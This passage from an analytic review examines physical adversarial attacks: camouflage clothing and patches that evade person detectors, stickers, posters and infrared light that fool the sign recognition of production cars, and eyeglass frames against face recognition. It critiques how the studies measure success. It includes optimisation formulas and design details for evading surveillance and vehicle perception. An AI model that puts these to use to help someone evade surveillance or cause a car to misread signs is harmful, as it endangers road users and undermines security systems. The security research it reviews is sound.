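The definition of success also makes the texture look more effective than it is. An attack counted as a success unless the detector drew a box that overlapped the true one by more than 0.5, measured as intersection over union. A later paper also led by Zhanhao Hu, *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023), tested Faster R-CNN on a rendered person in AdvTexture. The success rate was 99.98% at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5, but 21.73%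 at a threshold of 0.1 and 1.44% at 0.01. The detector had still drawn boxes on the person, though they fitted badly, so a surveillance system that raises an alarm for any person would have gone off.

The 93% for worn shirts may therefore overstate how well they hid people from Faster R-CNN. But the effect depends on the detector. When Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on YOLO v3, also in simulation, in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, AdvTexture's success rate fell only from 82.3% to 76.9% as the required overlap dropped from 0.5 to 0.01.

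### Camouflage fitted to a 3D body

AdvTexture looks like a bright abstract print, whereas a patch that Yu-Chih-Tuan Hu and colleagues published in 2021 was designed to look natural. They searched only among pictures that an image-generating network could produce, so the result might resemble a dog's head, for example. This restriction seems to have weakened the patch. When Yan and colleagues compared attacks on the INRIA photographs, it was less effective than the KU Leuven method against all eight detectors. It left YOLO v3 with an average precision of 34.93%, compared with 13.89% for the KU Leuven method. A dog's head on the front of a T-shirt may pass as normal, but Hu, Chu and colleagues pointed out that repeating it all over the garment would look odd.

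They chose camouflage because people already wear it all over. Their method, AdvCaT, limits the pattern to a few fixed colours and gives each one a set of control points on the cloth. Each pixel tends to take the colour of the nearest point. A strict rule would block the gradients, so they used probabilities:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{w_k(x)}{\sum_i w_i(x)},\qquad w_i(x)=\sum_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-b_{ij}\|_2}{\alpha}\right)$$

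Here $b_{ij}$ is the $j$th control point of colour $i$, and $p_k(x)$ is the probability that pixel $x$ takes colour $k$. If a pixel lies 1 unit from the only green point and 2 units from the only brown one, the probability of green is 73% with $\alpha=1$ and 99.3% with $\alpha=0.2$, which is close to the strict rule. The optimisation moves the points, which changes the shapes of the coloured areas. Gumbel-softmax approximates the random choice of a single colour in a way that lets gradients pass. The optimisation can also influence that choice, but the researchers limited how much, because full control made the pattern stronger but less like camouflage.

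Hu, Chu and colleagues fitted the pattern to a 3D model of a person in a T-shirt and trousers, rendered from all sides. Bending such clothes in a simulation is awkward because they are sewn from flat pieces. The side edges of the front and back meet on the body but lie far apart on the printed layout, so shifting the pattern across the layout would carry colours off the edge of one piece instead of onto the next. The team therefore made a second map in which the sewn edges touch, warped the pattern there and converted the result back to the printable layout. They also bent the 3D model itself.

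In simulation, the success rate was 99.36% against Faster R-CNN, 94.53% against YOLO v3 and 88.77% against deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector. Random camouflage succeeded in less than 6% of images. The test with people wearing the clothes covered only Faster R-CNN. Three actors turned in a circle 3 metres from the camera, indoors and outdoors, and the clothes worked in 85.94% of 192 frames. A version computed without the two kinds of bending worked in 19.27%, and random camouflage never did. This test was stricter than AdvTexture's in one respect, since a box needed an overlap of only 0.1 to count as a detection, though it also needed a confidence of at least 0.5.

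The researchers also asked 93 people to rate how natural eight T-shirts looked in pictures, on a scale from 1 to 7. AdvCaT scored 4.89, significantly higher than the other five adversarial patterns. Two shirts with common textures scored 6.08 and 5.05. The raters judged each shirt on its own, but a guard would see matching camouflage from neck to ankle.

### Optimising over a whole walk

A success rate per frame leaves out the order of the frames. A garment that works 90% of the time can still reveal its wearer in every video, because a single confident detection may be enough for an alarm. Zhou and colleagues optimised shirts, trousers and hats over complete walking sequences. For a sequence of $T$ frames, the loss is

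$$L_{seq}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,L(x_t),\qquad w_t=\frac{\exp(\gamma L(x_t))}{\sum_{k}\exp(\gamma L(x_k))}$$

$L(x_t)$ is the detector's confidence in the box that best fits the person in frame $t$. The weights focus the optimisation on the frames where the detector is most confident. With $\gamma=2$, as in the paper, two frames with confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 get weights of 0.83 and 0.17.

The patterns start from photographs of Southeast Asian-style garments for sale, reduced to six printable colours. They use control points, as in AdvCaT. A cloth simulator moves the clothes as the digital person walks, and randomly varies their weight and stiffness to imitate different fabrics. The virtual camera is 4 metres away and points down at an angle of 40 to 70 degrees.

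| Test against YOLO v3 | Simulated | Worn |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of frames in which the attack worked | 94.7% | 86.2% |
| Videos in which the detector never found the person | 73.6% | 39.6% |
| Share of frames without the hat | 70.9% | 61.7% |
| Share of frames without optimising over sequences | 86.1% | 71.3% |
| Share of frames without the cloth simulator | 58.3% | 56.6% |

Hiding the wearer for an entire video depended on both the sequence loss and the cloth simulator. When worn, clothes designed without the sequence loss did this in only 4.2% of videos, and clothes designed without the simulator in only 2.1%. Even clothes designed with both failed to hide the wearer throughout in more than half of the videos, which each lasted about three seconds.

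The camera angle probably helped the attack. In the tests on people wearing the clothes, the camera was 2.5 to 3 metres high and looked steeply down on a person who started 3 metres away. Zhou and colleagues report no results for ordinary clothes under these conditions. In their simulations, all the older patterns did much better from steep angles, even though only the new clothes had been optimised for raised cameras. AdvCaT, for example, rose from 21% at 40 degrees to 58.2% at 70 degrees. This suggests that YOLO v3 often misses people seen from above whatever they wear, and some of the 86.2% may come from such misses. The difference in optimisation also put the older patterns at a disadvantage in this comparison.

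### Camouflage tiles and a patch with three aims

Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, returned to camouflage and built it from small square tiles. They argued that control points shape the whole pattern, which makes it hard to refine one area. Their method optimises 76 tiles, each 64 pixels wide, and their arrangement. Each tile's four edges have codes, and the loss penalises neighbours whose codes do not match, abrupt colour changes at the joins, and heavy reuse of a few tiles. The method draws the texture with a single tile in each position, but calculates the gradients from the probabilities of all the tiles. It then renders the clothes on a realistic 3D figure in street scenes with sun, rain, dusk and night.

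In simulation, the tiles fooled YOLO v5 in 97.5% of images, compared with 73.6% for AdvCaT and 12.8% for random camouflage. The tiles improve mainly on other camouflage, since tiled copies of more conspicuous patterns did about as well, with 96.9% for AdvTexture.

Wang and colleagues also report an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors. This matches the figure for Zhou and colleagues' worn clothes, but it comes from simulation. They do not explain whether the average includes detectors other than the one each pattern was computed on. They also had the clothes made, and report a success rate above 90% from most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. They do not state in the main paper how many people or frames this physical test covered.

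Yan and colleagues went back to a patch but attacked several stages of detection at once. Their method, TriPatch, minimises

$$L_{total}=\lambda_{det}L_{det}+\lambda_{iou}L_{iou}+\lambda_{nms}L_{nms}+\lambda_{app}L_{app}$$

$L_{det}$ is the average confidence of the boxes labelled "person". $L_{iou}$ measures how well confident boxes fit the real person, so lowering it shifts them away from the correct position. $L_{nms}$ concerns non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes, and $L_{app}$ keeps the patch smooth and its colours moderate. The reasoning is that if an attack lowers only one score, the other stages may still detect the person.

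Their explanation of $L_{nms}$ does not quite fit its formula. They want confident boxes to eliminate each other as duplicates, but the term grows with the overlap between boxes, so minimising it moves them apart and more of them should be kept. The term may still help because it multiplies the overlap by the boxes' confidences, so lowering those confidences also reduces it. Removing any of the three attack terms weakened the patch in their tests.

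On the INRIA photographs, TriPatch reduced YOLO v8's average precision to 7.42% and YOLO v9's to 6.95%, less than half the figures for the 2019 method. The difference was small on YOLO v3, at 11.98% compared with 13.89% for the 2019 method. Yan and colleagues describe an attacker who sees only the detector's output, but for these results they computed each patch on the same detector they attacked. In the worn tests, volunteers carried a patch 24 centimetres square, only 0.5 to 1.5 metres from the camera.

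### Distance, unfamiliar detectors and bystanders

Most tests of worn clothing placed the camera closer than a typical surveillance camera would be. AdvTexture's success rate against YOLO v2 fell from 79.1% at 1.6 metres to 25.7% at 7 metres. Xu and colleagues' T-shirt worked well up to about 4 metres, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not capture its pattern clearly. AdvCaT's success rate stayed above 61.5% at distances under 4 metres. Zhao and colleagues' stickers, by contrast, hid stop signs better from far away than from close up.

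AdvTiles, the newest camouflage, works at longer range, at least in simulation. It hid the person in 93% of images at 6 metres and 60.8% at 9 metres. But random camouflage also hid the person more often at a distance, in 32.2% of images at 9 metres compared with 16.8% at 3 metres, and AdvTiles' advantage over it shrank from 79 percentage points to 29.

Adversarial patterns have become better at fooling detectors they were not computed on, though unevenly. The AdvTexture shirt computed on YOLO v2 never fooled Faster R-CNN when worn, while the one computed on Faster R-CNN fooled YOLO v2 61.7% of the time and RetinaNet 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues found the reverse in digital tests, where patterns from YOLO v2 transferred better, so digital rankings may not hold for real clothing. AdvCaT's transfer was also uneven in simulation, where camouflage computed on Faster R-CNN worked in 92.22%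 of images against the closely related Mask R-CNN but in fewer than 30% against YOLO v3.

Zhou and colleagues' clothes provide the best evidence that attacks using real garments transfer between detectors. Their pattern was computed only on YOLO v3, but the clothes worked in 84.1% of frames against YOLO v8, 80.9% against YOLOX, 69.6% against SSD and 62.8% against deformable DETR. Without a comparison with ordinary clothes, these rates may partly reflect how well each detector copes with a steep view. None of these detectors had a defence. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) covers detectors that do.

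Researchers have tested these clothes on detectors far more often than on bystanders. Zhou and colleagues call their clothes natural, as do Wang and colleagues, but neither paper's main experiments include ratings like those for AdvCaT. Better concealment has also required more clothing. The 2020 T-shirt had a single printed area on the front, AdvCaT needed matching trousers, and Zhou and colleagues' outfit lost about a quarter of its success rate without the hat. A person dressed in one busy pattern from head to ankle may evade the detector but still be easy for a human guard to pick out and describe.

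## The attacks tested on cars and cameras on sale

Zhou and colleagues tested their outfits on detectors they ran themselves, as had nearly everyone who attacked sign or pedestrian detectors before them. A car on sale is harder to study because the manufacturer keeps its detection model secret and the driver sees only the signs that appear on a display. An attacker therefore has to develop an attack on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the car.

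A few earlier studies each tested attacks on one car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, and describes this as the first such success. In 2022, Jia and colleagues tested an attack called FTE on one car of unknown model, and in 2024 Sato and colleagues tested pictures from an image generator on a Tesla. Testing one car can reveal a weakness in that product, but not how common the weakness is. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore tested four cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at a security conference in February 2025.

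### Four cars on the roof of a car park

The four cars came from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The researchers do not say which one they left out, and call the others C1 to C4 to protect the manufacturers. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both.

Wang and colleagues chose three hiding attacks that had already transferred between detectors in physical tests: RP2 for detectors, Zhao and colleagues' stickers, and FTE. None had public code, so the team rebuilt each one with advice from its original authors. Their versions of RP2 and FTE came within about 3 percentage points of the published success rates, and their version of Zhao and colleagues' stickers reached 84.5%, compared with 60.5% for the original. Poor copying is therefore unlikely to explain the results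 on the cars.

They computed each attack on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and for a 25 mph speed limit sign. Each of the five functions across the four cars therefore faced six altered signs, for a total of 30 combinations.

The researchers drove past each sign three times on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. An attack failed if the car's display showed the stop sign before the car passed it, or showed the speed limit as the car passed the sign, which is when these cars normally show a new limit. All four cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run. The signs stood on the roof only for the test, so the cars could not have known about them from a map.

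In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed all three times. In the other two, both against C2's stop sign function, it worked all three times. One was RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN, and the other was Zhao and colleagues' stickers computed on YOLO v5. Neither attack worked when the researchers swapped the surrogates. The published transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work on a product. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, but fooled no car, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and worked on C2.

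Wang and colleagues compare their rate of 6.67% (two out of 30 combinations) with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers, but the two rates measure different things. The original rates are mostly the share of video frames in which another research detector missed the sign, while the new rate is the share of combinations in which a car never displayed the sign. An attack that hides a sign in half of all frames may never hide it for a car's whole approach, so the rates would differ even if the cars used the same detectors as the papers.

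Three runs per combination are also few, although the earlier tests on cars had tried each attack only once. Wang and colleagues write that they cannot calculate significance for a single combination because its three results never varied. An exact binomial calculation is possible without variation. At the 95% confidence level, three failures out of three are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, and three successes out of three with a rate as low as 37%. Together, the 84 failed drives are much stronger evidence than the three runs of any one combination.

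The low speed probably helped the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The cars therefore had about six times as long to detect each sign as they would have on an ordinary street, where some of the attacks that failed on the roof might do better. The two successes are more impressive because C2 missed the sign throughout a long, slow approach.

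The researchers estimate that their results can represent at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure looks more like a maximum, because they added up the total sales of all five brands on the list but tested only four, and only one model from each. If the untested brand was Toyota, the largest of the five, the share would be about 19%, and even that assumes every model of a brand uses the same system.

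### Signs that a car remembers

While testing C2, the researchers noticed that it kept a detected stop sign on its display until it had driven past the sign. To find out how long the cars could keep a sign in memory, they parked each one, showed a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the empty spot.

C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there, even after 60 seconds, while C1 did not retain the stop sign in any run. C3 and C4, for example, displayed the speed limit as they passed the place where the sign had stood. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame, usually drops a lost object within about three seconds. Wang and colleagues call the longer memory spatial memorisation, because the car seems to store a sign's type and position and delete them only after passing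 it.

Such a memory makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. A hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could store the sign, whereas an appearing attack has to work only once. Suppose an approach contains ten such moments, all independent. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment has a $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, chance of hiding it for the whole approach. An attack with a 10% chance of producing a fake sign at each moment has a $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once.

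The researchers turned this reasoning into two measures of success, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_{HA}^{\,i}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}},\qquad \mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-f_{AA}^{\,i}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from which the detector can find an unaltered sign, and $n$ is the number of equal segments that distance is divided into. The attack works in a share $f^{\,i}$ of the frames in segment $i$, $v$ is the car's speed, and $t$ is the minimum time the car must detect a sign to store it. The exponent is the number of chances the car has to store the sign in each segment.

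RP2's success rate against YOLO v2, the detector it was designed for, averages 56.8%, but its SysHA is much lower. In successive 5-metre segments, from nearest to farthest, the success rates were 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100%. A car travelling at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres per second. If it needs one second to store a sign, the exponent is 5/13.4, or 0.37, and SysHA is 15%. If it needs half a second, SysHA is only 2%. Wang and colleagues averaged SysHA over three speeds and over values of $t$, the time needed to store a sign, from 0.05 to 1 second, and got 6.6%. The true value of $t$ is unknown because the three cars remembered the sign even after one second, the shortest display tested.

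They also prove that if both kinds of attack have the same success rate in every segment, SysAA is at least as high as SysHA. With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking succeeds 97% of the time. The proof treats the exponent as 1, but the result also holds for other values, provided the sign is in view for at least time $t$.

The formulas also assume that the chances are independent, but failures in a real approach tend to cluster, as they do in neighbouring video frames. If the ten moments in the example always succeeded or failed together, the hiding attack would work 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%. The true rates are probably in between, which makes SysHA too low and SysAA too high.

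Even so, the choice of measure can reverse a comparison between attacks. In a white-box test of Zhao and colleagues' two attacks, the hiding attack worked in about three times as many frames as the appearing attack. With memory taken into account, the hiding attack scored 45.1% and the appearing attack 87.6%. On six other detectors, the scores were 12.4% and 64.2% respectively. Zhao and colleagues' nesting of one pattern inside another raised an appearing attack's average success per frame by 22 percentage points, but its SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

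Wang and colleagues tried only hiding attacks on the four cars, so their figures for fake signs come from research detectors and these formulas. UC Irvine did not make this distinction when it announced the study, saying that the stickers could also make nonexistent signs appear to some vehicles. It also quoted the lead author as saying that anyone would need only a computer with a graphics card, a colour printer and free software to defeat sign recognition in autonomous vehicles. The researchers used these tools and failed in 28 of 30 combinations.

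### Why memory cannot be the whole explanation

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason why the attacks did so badly on the cars. When they applied SysHA to the three attacks on six research detectors, the average success rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, which is much closer to the 6.67% on the cars. But the results for each car do not fit this explanation well:

| Car | Sign | Attacks that worked | Remembers the sign |
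|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Memory does not appear to have been the main protection. C1 forgets a stop sign as soon as the sign disappears, yet it resisted all six attacks, so something else must have protected it. The only function that any attack defeated belongs to C2, which does remember stop signs, so memory was not enough to protect that car.

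The scoring may explain part of this. Read literally, the rule for stop signs counts an attack as a failure if the car displays the sign at any time before passing it. A single brief detection would then make the attack a failure on any car, whether or not the car remembered the sign afterward. C1 may have missed the altered signs for much of each approach and still received a perfect score. The paper doesn't report how long C1 displayed them.

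The cars' detectors probably differ too. Wang and colleagues suggest that C2 may be easier to attack because its manufacturer adjusted the system to avoid false alarms, or because it uses an older model (new designs take years to reach a car). The first explanation is plausible because a stop sign is easier to hide from a system that reports one only when it is very confident. The researchers could not test either explanation without access to the software.

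### Whether a hidden sign makes a car drive on

A dashboard display shows what a car has recognised, but not what an automated car would do in response. Two years earlier, Wang, Luo and colleagues had studied this in a simulator for *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). They printed altered stop signs, filmed them with a phone from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often four detectors detected the signs at each distance. They then randomly deleted the simulated car's detections of the stop sign to match those rates.

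The simulated car also had the software that normally follows a detector: a tracker, a planner that decided when to stop, and a controller that applied the brakes. The researchers tested five pairs of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The car never crossed the stop line, although the best attack succeeded in an average of 71.2% of frames.

The attacks failed because they were weak at distances where a car still had room to brake. At 30 mph, a car needed about 15 metres to brake. At 15 to 20 metres, YOLO v3 still detected a sign with Zhao and colleagues' stickers in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker had registered the sign before the car had to brake.

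The 71.2% figure is also misleading. It is RP2's success rate against YOLO v2, which never detected even the unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away. The researchers counted every missed detection beyond that distance as a success for the attack. Scored the same way, the unaltered sign would have a success rate of 66%. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The later study's average of 56.8% for RP2 has the same flaw because it uses the same measurements.

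Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for a moving car. Earlier methods had trained their patterns on signs of all sizes equally, but a camera in a moving car does not see all sizes equally often. If a sign of width $L$ is at distance $D$ from a camera with focal length $f$, its width in the image is

$$s=\frac{Lf}{D}$$

At a steady speed $v$, with $\eta$ frames per second, the number of frames for each small step in size is

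$$\frac{dF}{ds}=\frac{\eta L f}{v\,s^2}$$

As the car approaches, a distant sign grows slowly in the image and a near one grows fast, so doubling the sign's size leaves a quarter as many frames. The new method used sign sizes in these proportions. It also excluded distances at which the car could no longer stop in time and distances from which a detector could not find the sign anyway.

With both changes, the simulated car ran the stop sign in about 70% of trials on average, but the rate varied widely with speed. FTE computed on YOLO v5 caused violations in 100% of trials at 35 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 10% at 25 mph, where it also needed a further adjustment. A faster car has to brake earlier, when the sign still looks small and is easier to hide.

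The finding that the original attacks never worked also depends on how the car brakes. When the researchers made the car brake more gently at 35 mph, the original FTE attack caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a simulated car also failed to stop at an altered stop sign, but it was travelling at 85 km/h (53 mph), much faster than most traffic approaching a stop sign.

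The redesigned patterns might do worse on a car like C2. The simulated tracker dropped a sign after it had gone undetected for a certain number of frames, whereas C2 would keep it in memory. The later study did not test these patterns on cars because nobody had shown that they transferred to other detectors.

### Sign attacks from 2025 and 2026

If memory makes it easier to fake a sign, an appearing attack should do better on real cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried one on two production cars. Their method, DiffSign, uses Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random noise into a picture that matches a written description. The optimisation adjusts the noise until YOLO v5 detects a chosen sign in the picture. It also uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches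 a text, to help keep out words and numbers that would make a person see a real sign. The resulting pictures look more like street art or advertisements than coloured static.

The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The posters worked in 83.3% of frames overall. Fake speed limit signs worked in more than 96% of frames in any light, but the success rate of fake stop signs fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 47.8% at night. In a straight-on test in sunshine, the stop sign posters also fooled six detectors that the researchers had not used to compute them, with average success rates from 64% to 100%.

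The experimenters drove the cars past the posters ten times in each scenario, with the poster either in front of the car or off to one side. One of them watched the display from the back seat. They cleared each car's memory between runs, as the earlier study recommends. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs.

This is by far the highest success rate in a test on more than one car, and it fits the prediction that faking a sign is easier than hiding one. But it can't be compared directly with the earlier study's results, because the cars, signs and patterns all differed. Ma and colleagues did not try a fake stop sign on either car, but they calculate that memory would raise the success rate for stop signs to 100%, even at night. They also report no drives past ordinary posters, although cars would presumably mistake few of those for speed limit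 signs.

They tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, where the car stopped for the fake stop sign in all ten runs. It never stopped for older patterns, including Zhao and colleagues' poster, because its detector recognised them only at close range. This points to a weakness in SysAA, which counts a detection at 5 metres as a full success even if the car has no time to react.

The posters are less noticeable than older patterns but still conspicuous. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, and 41% thought it was likely to appear in daily life, compared with 12% for Zhao and colleagues' poster.

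Other recent attacks have been tested in conditions less like those on a road. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) put their pattern in a thin ring around the edge of a sign, where it covers less than 10% of the image on average and leaves the number or symbol clear. They printed altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and cropped the pictures. The pattern fooled the classifier it was computed on in 78.3% of photographs and three others in 43% to 52%. The researchers didn't test the pattern on a detector or a car, and even their longest distance was slightly less than the shortest in the 2017 RP2 experiments, 5 feet (1.52 metres).

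*Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) tested patches made with an image generator, filming them with the camera of a Quanser QCar, a small research vehicle. The patches lowered a YOLO v5 detector's confidence score for the stop sign at various distances. A lower score does not necessarily mean that the detector missed the sign. The QCar was also running the researchers' own detector, so the test did not cover a product that drivers can buy.

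Infrared light can change how a sign appears to a camera without leaving anything on the sign that a person could see. Many cameras detect near-infrared light, and car manufacturers often leave out the filter that would block it because the extra light helps at night. Earlier attacks shone infrared lasers at signs, using equipment that cost thousands of dollars. They could make a classifier mislabel a sign, but the attacker couldn't choose which wrong label it gave.

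*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2026) replaces the laser with an infrared torch and a printed transparent film, which together cost less than $50. The film blocks some of the light, casting a pattern of squares on the sign. The researchers drove past at 30 km/h with their own camera, and their classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit in 84.5% of frames. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) instead uses a persistence-of-vision display, which draws a picture with rapidly flashing lights, so an attacker can change the pattern or switch it on for one particular car.

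Zimmer and colleagues say they tested no manufacturer's system, though they reported their findings to Tesla, Mercedes and Mobileye, among others. Daylight would also seriously limit the attack, making it mainly a threat at dusk, at night or in deep shade. Their torch produced clear patterns in light of up to 1,100 lux, while Ma and colleagues measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day, and the tests on the four cars took place at 25,000 lux or more.

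### Pedestrian detection in cars and cameras

Nobody appears to have run a similar test of adversarial clothing on the pedestrian detectors in cars on sale. The closest evidence comes from simulations and from researchers' own cameras.

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested Xu and colleagues' T-shirt attack in their simulator, using patterns pasted into real footage. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with the original method and 82% with their redesigned one. With the original pattern and YOLO v5 as the detector, there were no collisions at 25 mph, but the car hit the pedestrian in 60% of runs at 35 mph. They give no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so it is unclear how many of these collisions would have happened without the pattern. A production car may also have radar, which a printed shirt would not fool.

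For *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers drove a real car towards a pedestrian who had an A4 patch on their chest. A phone inside the car filmed the approach from 20 metres at about 7 km/h, and the researchers ran a detector on the video. They measured the longest unbroken period in which the detector missed the pedestrian, which is more relevant to a collision than the total number of missed frames. They did not test the car's own safety system.

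A claim about cameras in *DAP* (Guesmi, Ding and colleagues, 2023) needs similar care. The paper describes a T-shirt patch that looks like a dog or another familiar picture. It is called a Dynamic Adversarial Patch because the optimisation simulates creases in the cloth. The abstract reports a physical success rate of 65% against a detector "deployed in edge-based smart cameras", meaning cameras that analyse the video themselves instead of sending it to a server.

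The researchers filmed a person about 3 metres away in two videos, one for their own patch and one for an older design, and ran YOLOv3-tiny, a small public detector, on the frames. They name no camera product. The 65% figure does not appear in the table of results for these videos either. The table's main number, 92%, is the share of missed detections that occurred while the patch was visible. That share depends on how long the wearer kept the patch uncovered, so it is not the probability that the patch hides someone. If the patch were visible in 92% of frames and had no effect, about 92% of the misses would still occur while it was visible.

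Clothing can affect the systems in production cars, but the evidence comes from clothes that weren't designed to fool them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, tested automatic emergency braking at night in a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester, Motor1 reported. Some of the systems failed to detect pedestrians in high-visibility clothing. The institute's president, David Harkey, said in Auto Service World's *Why pedestrian safety clothing may confuse automated crash prevention systems* that some manufacturers needed to adjust their systems. Reflective clothing sends a car's headlights back to its camera, whereas an adversarial print relies on the camera capturing its shapes and colours, so a system that fails with one may cope with the other.

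## Eyeglass frames, hats and stickers against face recognition

The boards and clothes were meant to stop a detector from reporting a person. An attack on face recognition usually leaves the face easy to find and tries to change the name the software gives it. Researchers have done this with printed glasses, stickers, masks, paint and projected light.

### How a recogniser compares two faces

*Adversarial Mask* (Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps a camera system uses to recognise people. First, a face detector finds and crops each face in the video frame. The software then turns and scales the crop to align the eyes, nose and mouth with standard positions. A neural network converts the aligned picture, often only 112 by 112 pixels, into a face embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Finally, the system compares this list with the stored embeddings of known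 people.

Training teaches the network to give two photographs of one person similar embeddings and photographs of different people dissimilar ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) use in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*. For the embeddings $u$ and $v$ of two photographs, it is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

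The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. If embeddings had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) a similarity of 0. The system treats two photographs as showing the same person if their similarity exceeds a threshold $\delta$.

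Verification checks whether a face belongs to a particular person, such as a phone's owner, and needs only that person's stored embedding. Identification determines who someone is by searching all the stored embeddings for the most similar one and accepting it if it passes the threshold. Face detection comes before either and determines only whether there is a face in the picture.

Dodging means not being recognised as oneself, and impersonation means being recognised as a chosen other person. Suppose a system has stored Anna and Ben, and its threshold is 0.4. These invented values show what a pattern on Anna's face has to do:

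| Photograph of Anna | Similarity to Anna | Similarity to Ben | "Who is this?" | "Is this Ben?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.72 | 0.05 | Anna | No |
| Dodging pattern | 0.22 | 0.08 | Unknown | No |
| Strong impersonation pattern | 0.25 | 0.58 | Ben | Yes |
| Weak impersonation pattern | 0.50 | 0.45 | Anna | Yes |

Dodging lowers the similarity between the wearer's face and their own enrolled photo below the match threshold, while impersonation raises the similarity to someone else's photo above it. If Anna wears a weak pattern that raises her similarity to Ben just above the threshold, she would unlock Ben's phone. A camera system that also has Anna enrolled would still identify her correctly, because her face matches her own photo better than Ben's.

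A stricter threshold therefore makes dodging easier and impersonation harder. At a threshold of 0.6, the strong impersonation pattern would fail, while a dodging pattern would only need to lower Anna's score from 0.72 to 0.59. Thresholds vary a great deal in practice, so a success rate for a face attack means little unless the threshold is also given. For ArcFace, a public recogniser that many of these attacks target, *AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019) cites values from 0.328, if the system may wrongly accept 10% of strangers, to 0.823, if it may wrongly accept only 0.1%.

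### Printed eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues chose glasses because people wear them anyway, so an attacker could plausibly deny doing anything unusual. The frames covered about 6.5% of the aligned face image, and the optimisation could change only their colours.

Each network in this 2016 study was a classifier that output a probability for each enrolled person, rather than comparing embeddings. The researchers began with a 39-layer network that others had trained on 2,622 celebrities. Since it could not recognise anyone in their laboratory, they kept its first 37 layers and trained new final layers on about 40 photographs per person. One version covered ten people, five from the laboratory and five celebrities, and identified 97.43% of new photographs correctly. The other covered 143 people, 140 celebrities and three of the researchers, and identified 96.75% correctly.

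The loss for person $c$ is

$$\mathrm{softmaxloss}(f(x),c)=-\log\frac{e^{\langle h_c,f(x)\rangle}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\langle h_i,f(x)\rangle}}$$

In this formula $f(x)$ is the list of $N$ probabilities, and $h_c$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place of person $c$, so $\langle h_c,f(x)\rangle$ picks out that person's probability. The loss falls as the probability rises. To impersonate a target $c_t$, the attacker looks for the colour change $r$ that solves

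$$\arg\min_r\;\sum_{x\in X}\mathrm{softmaxloss}(f(x+r),c_t)+\kappa_1\,TV(r)+\kappa_2\,\mathrm{NPS}(r)$$

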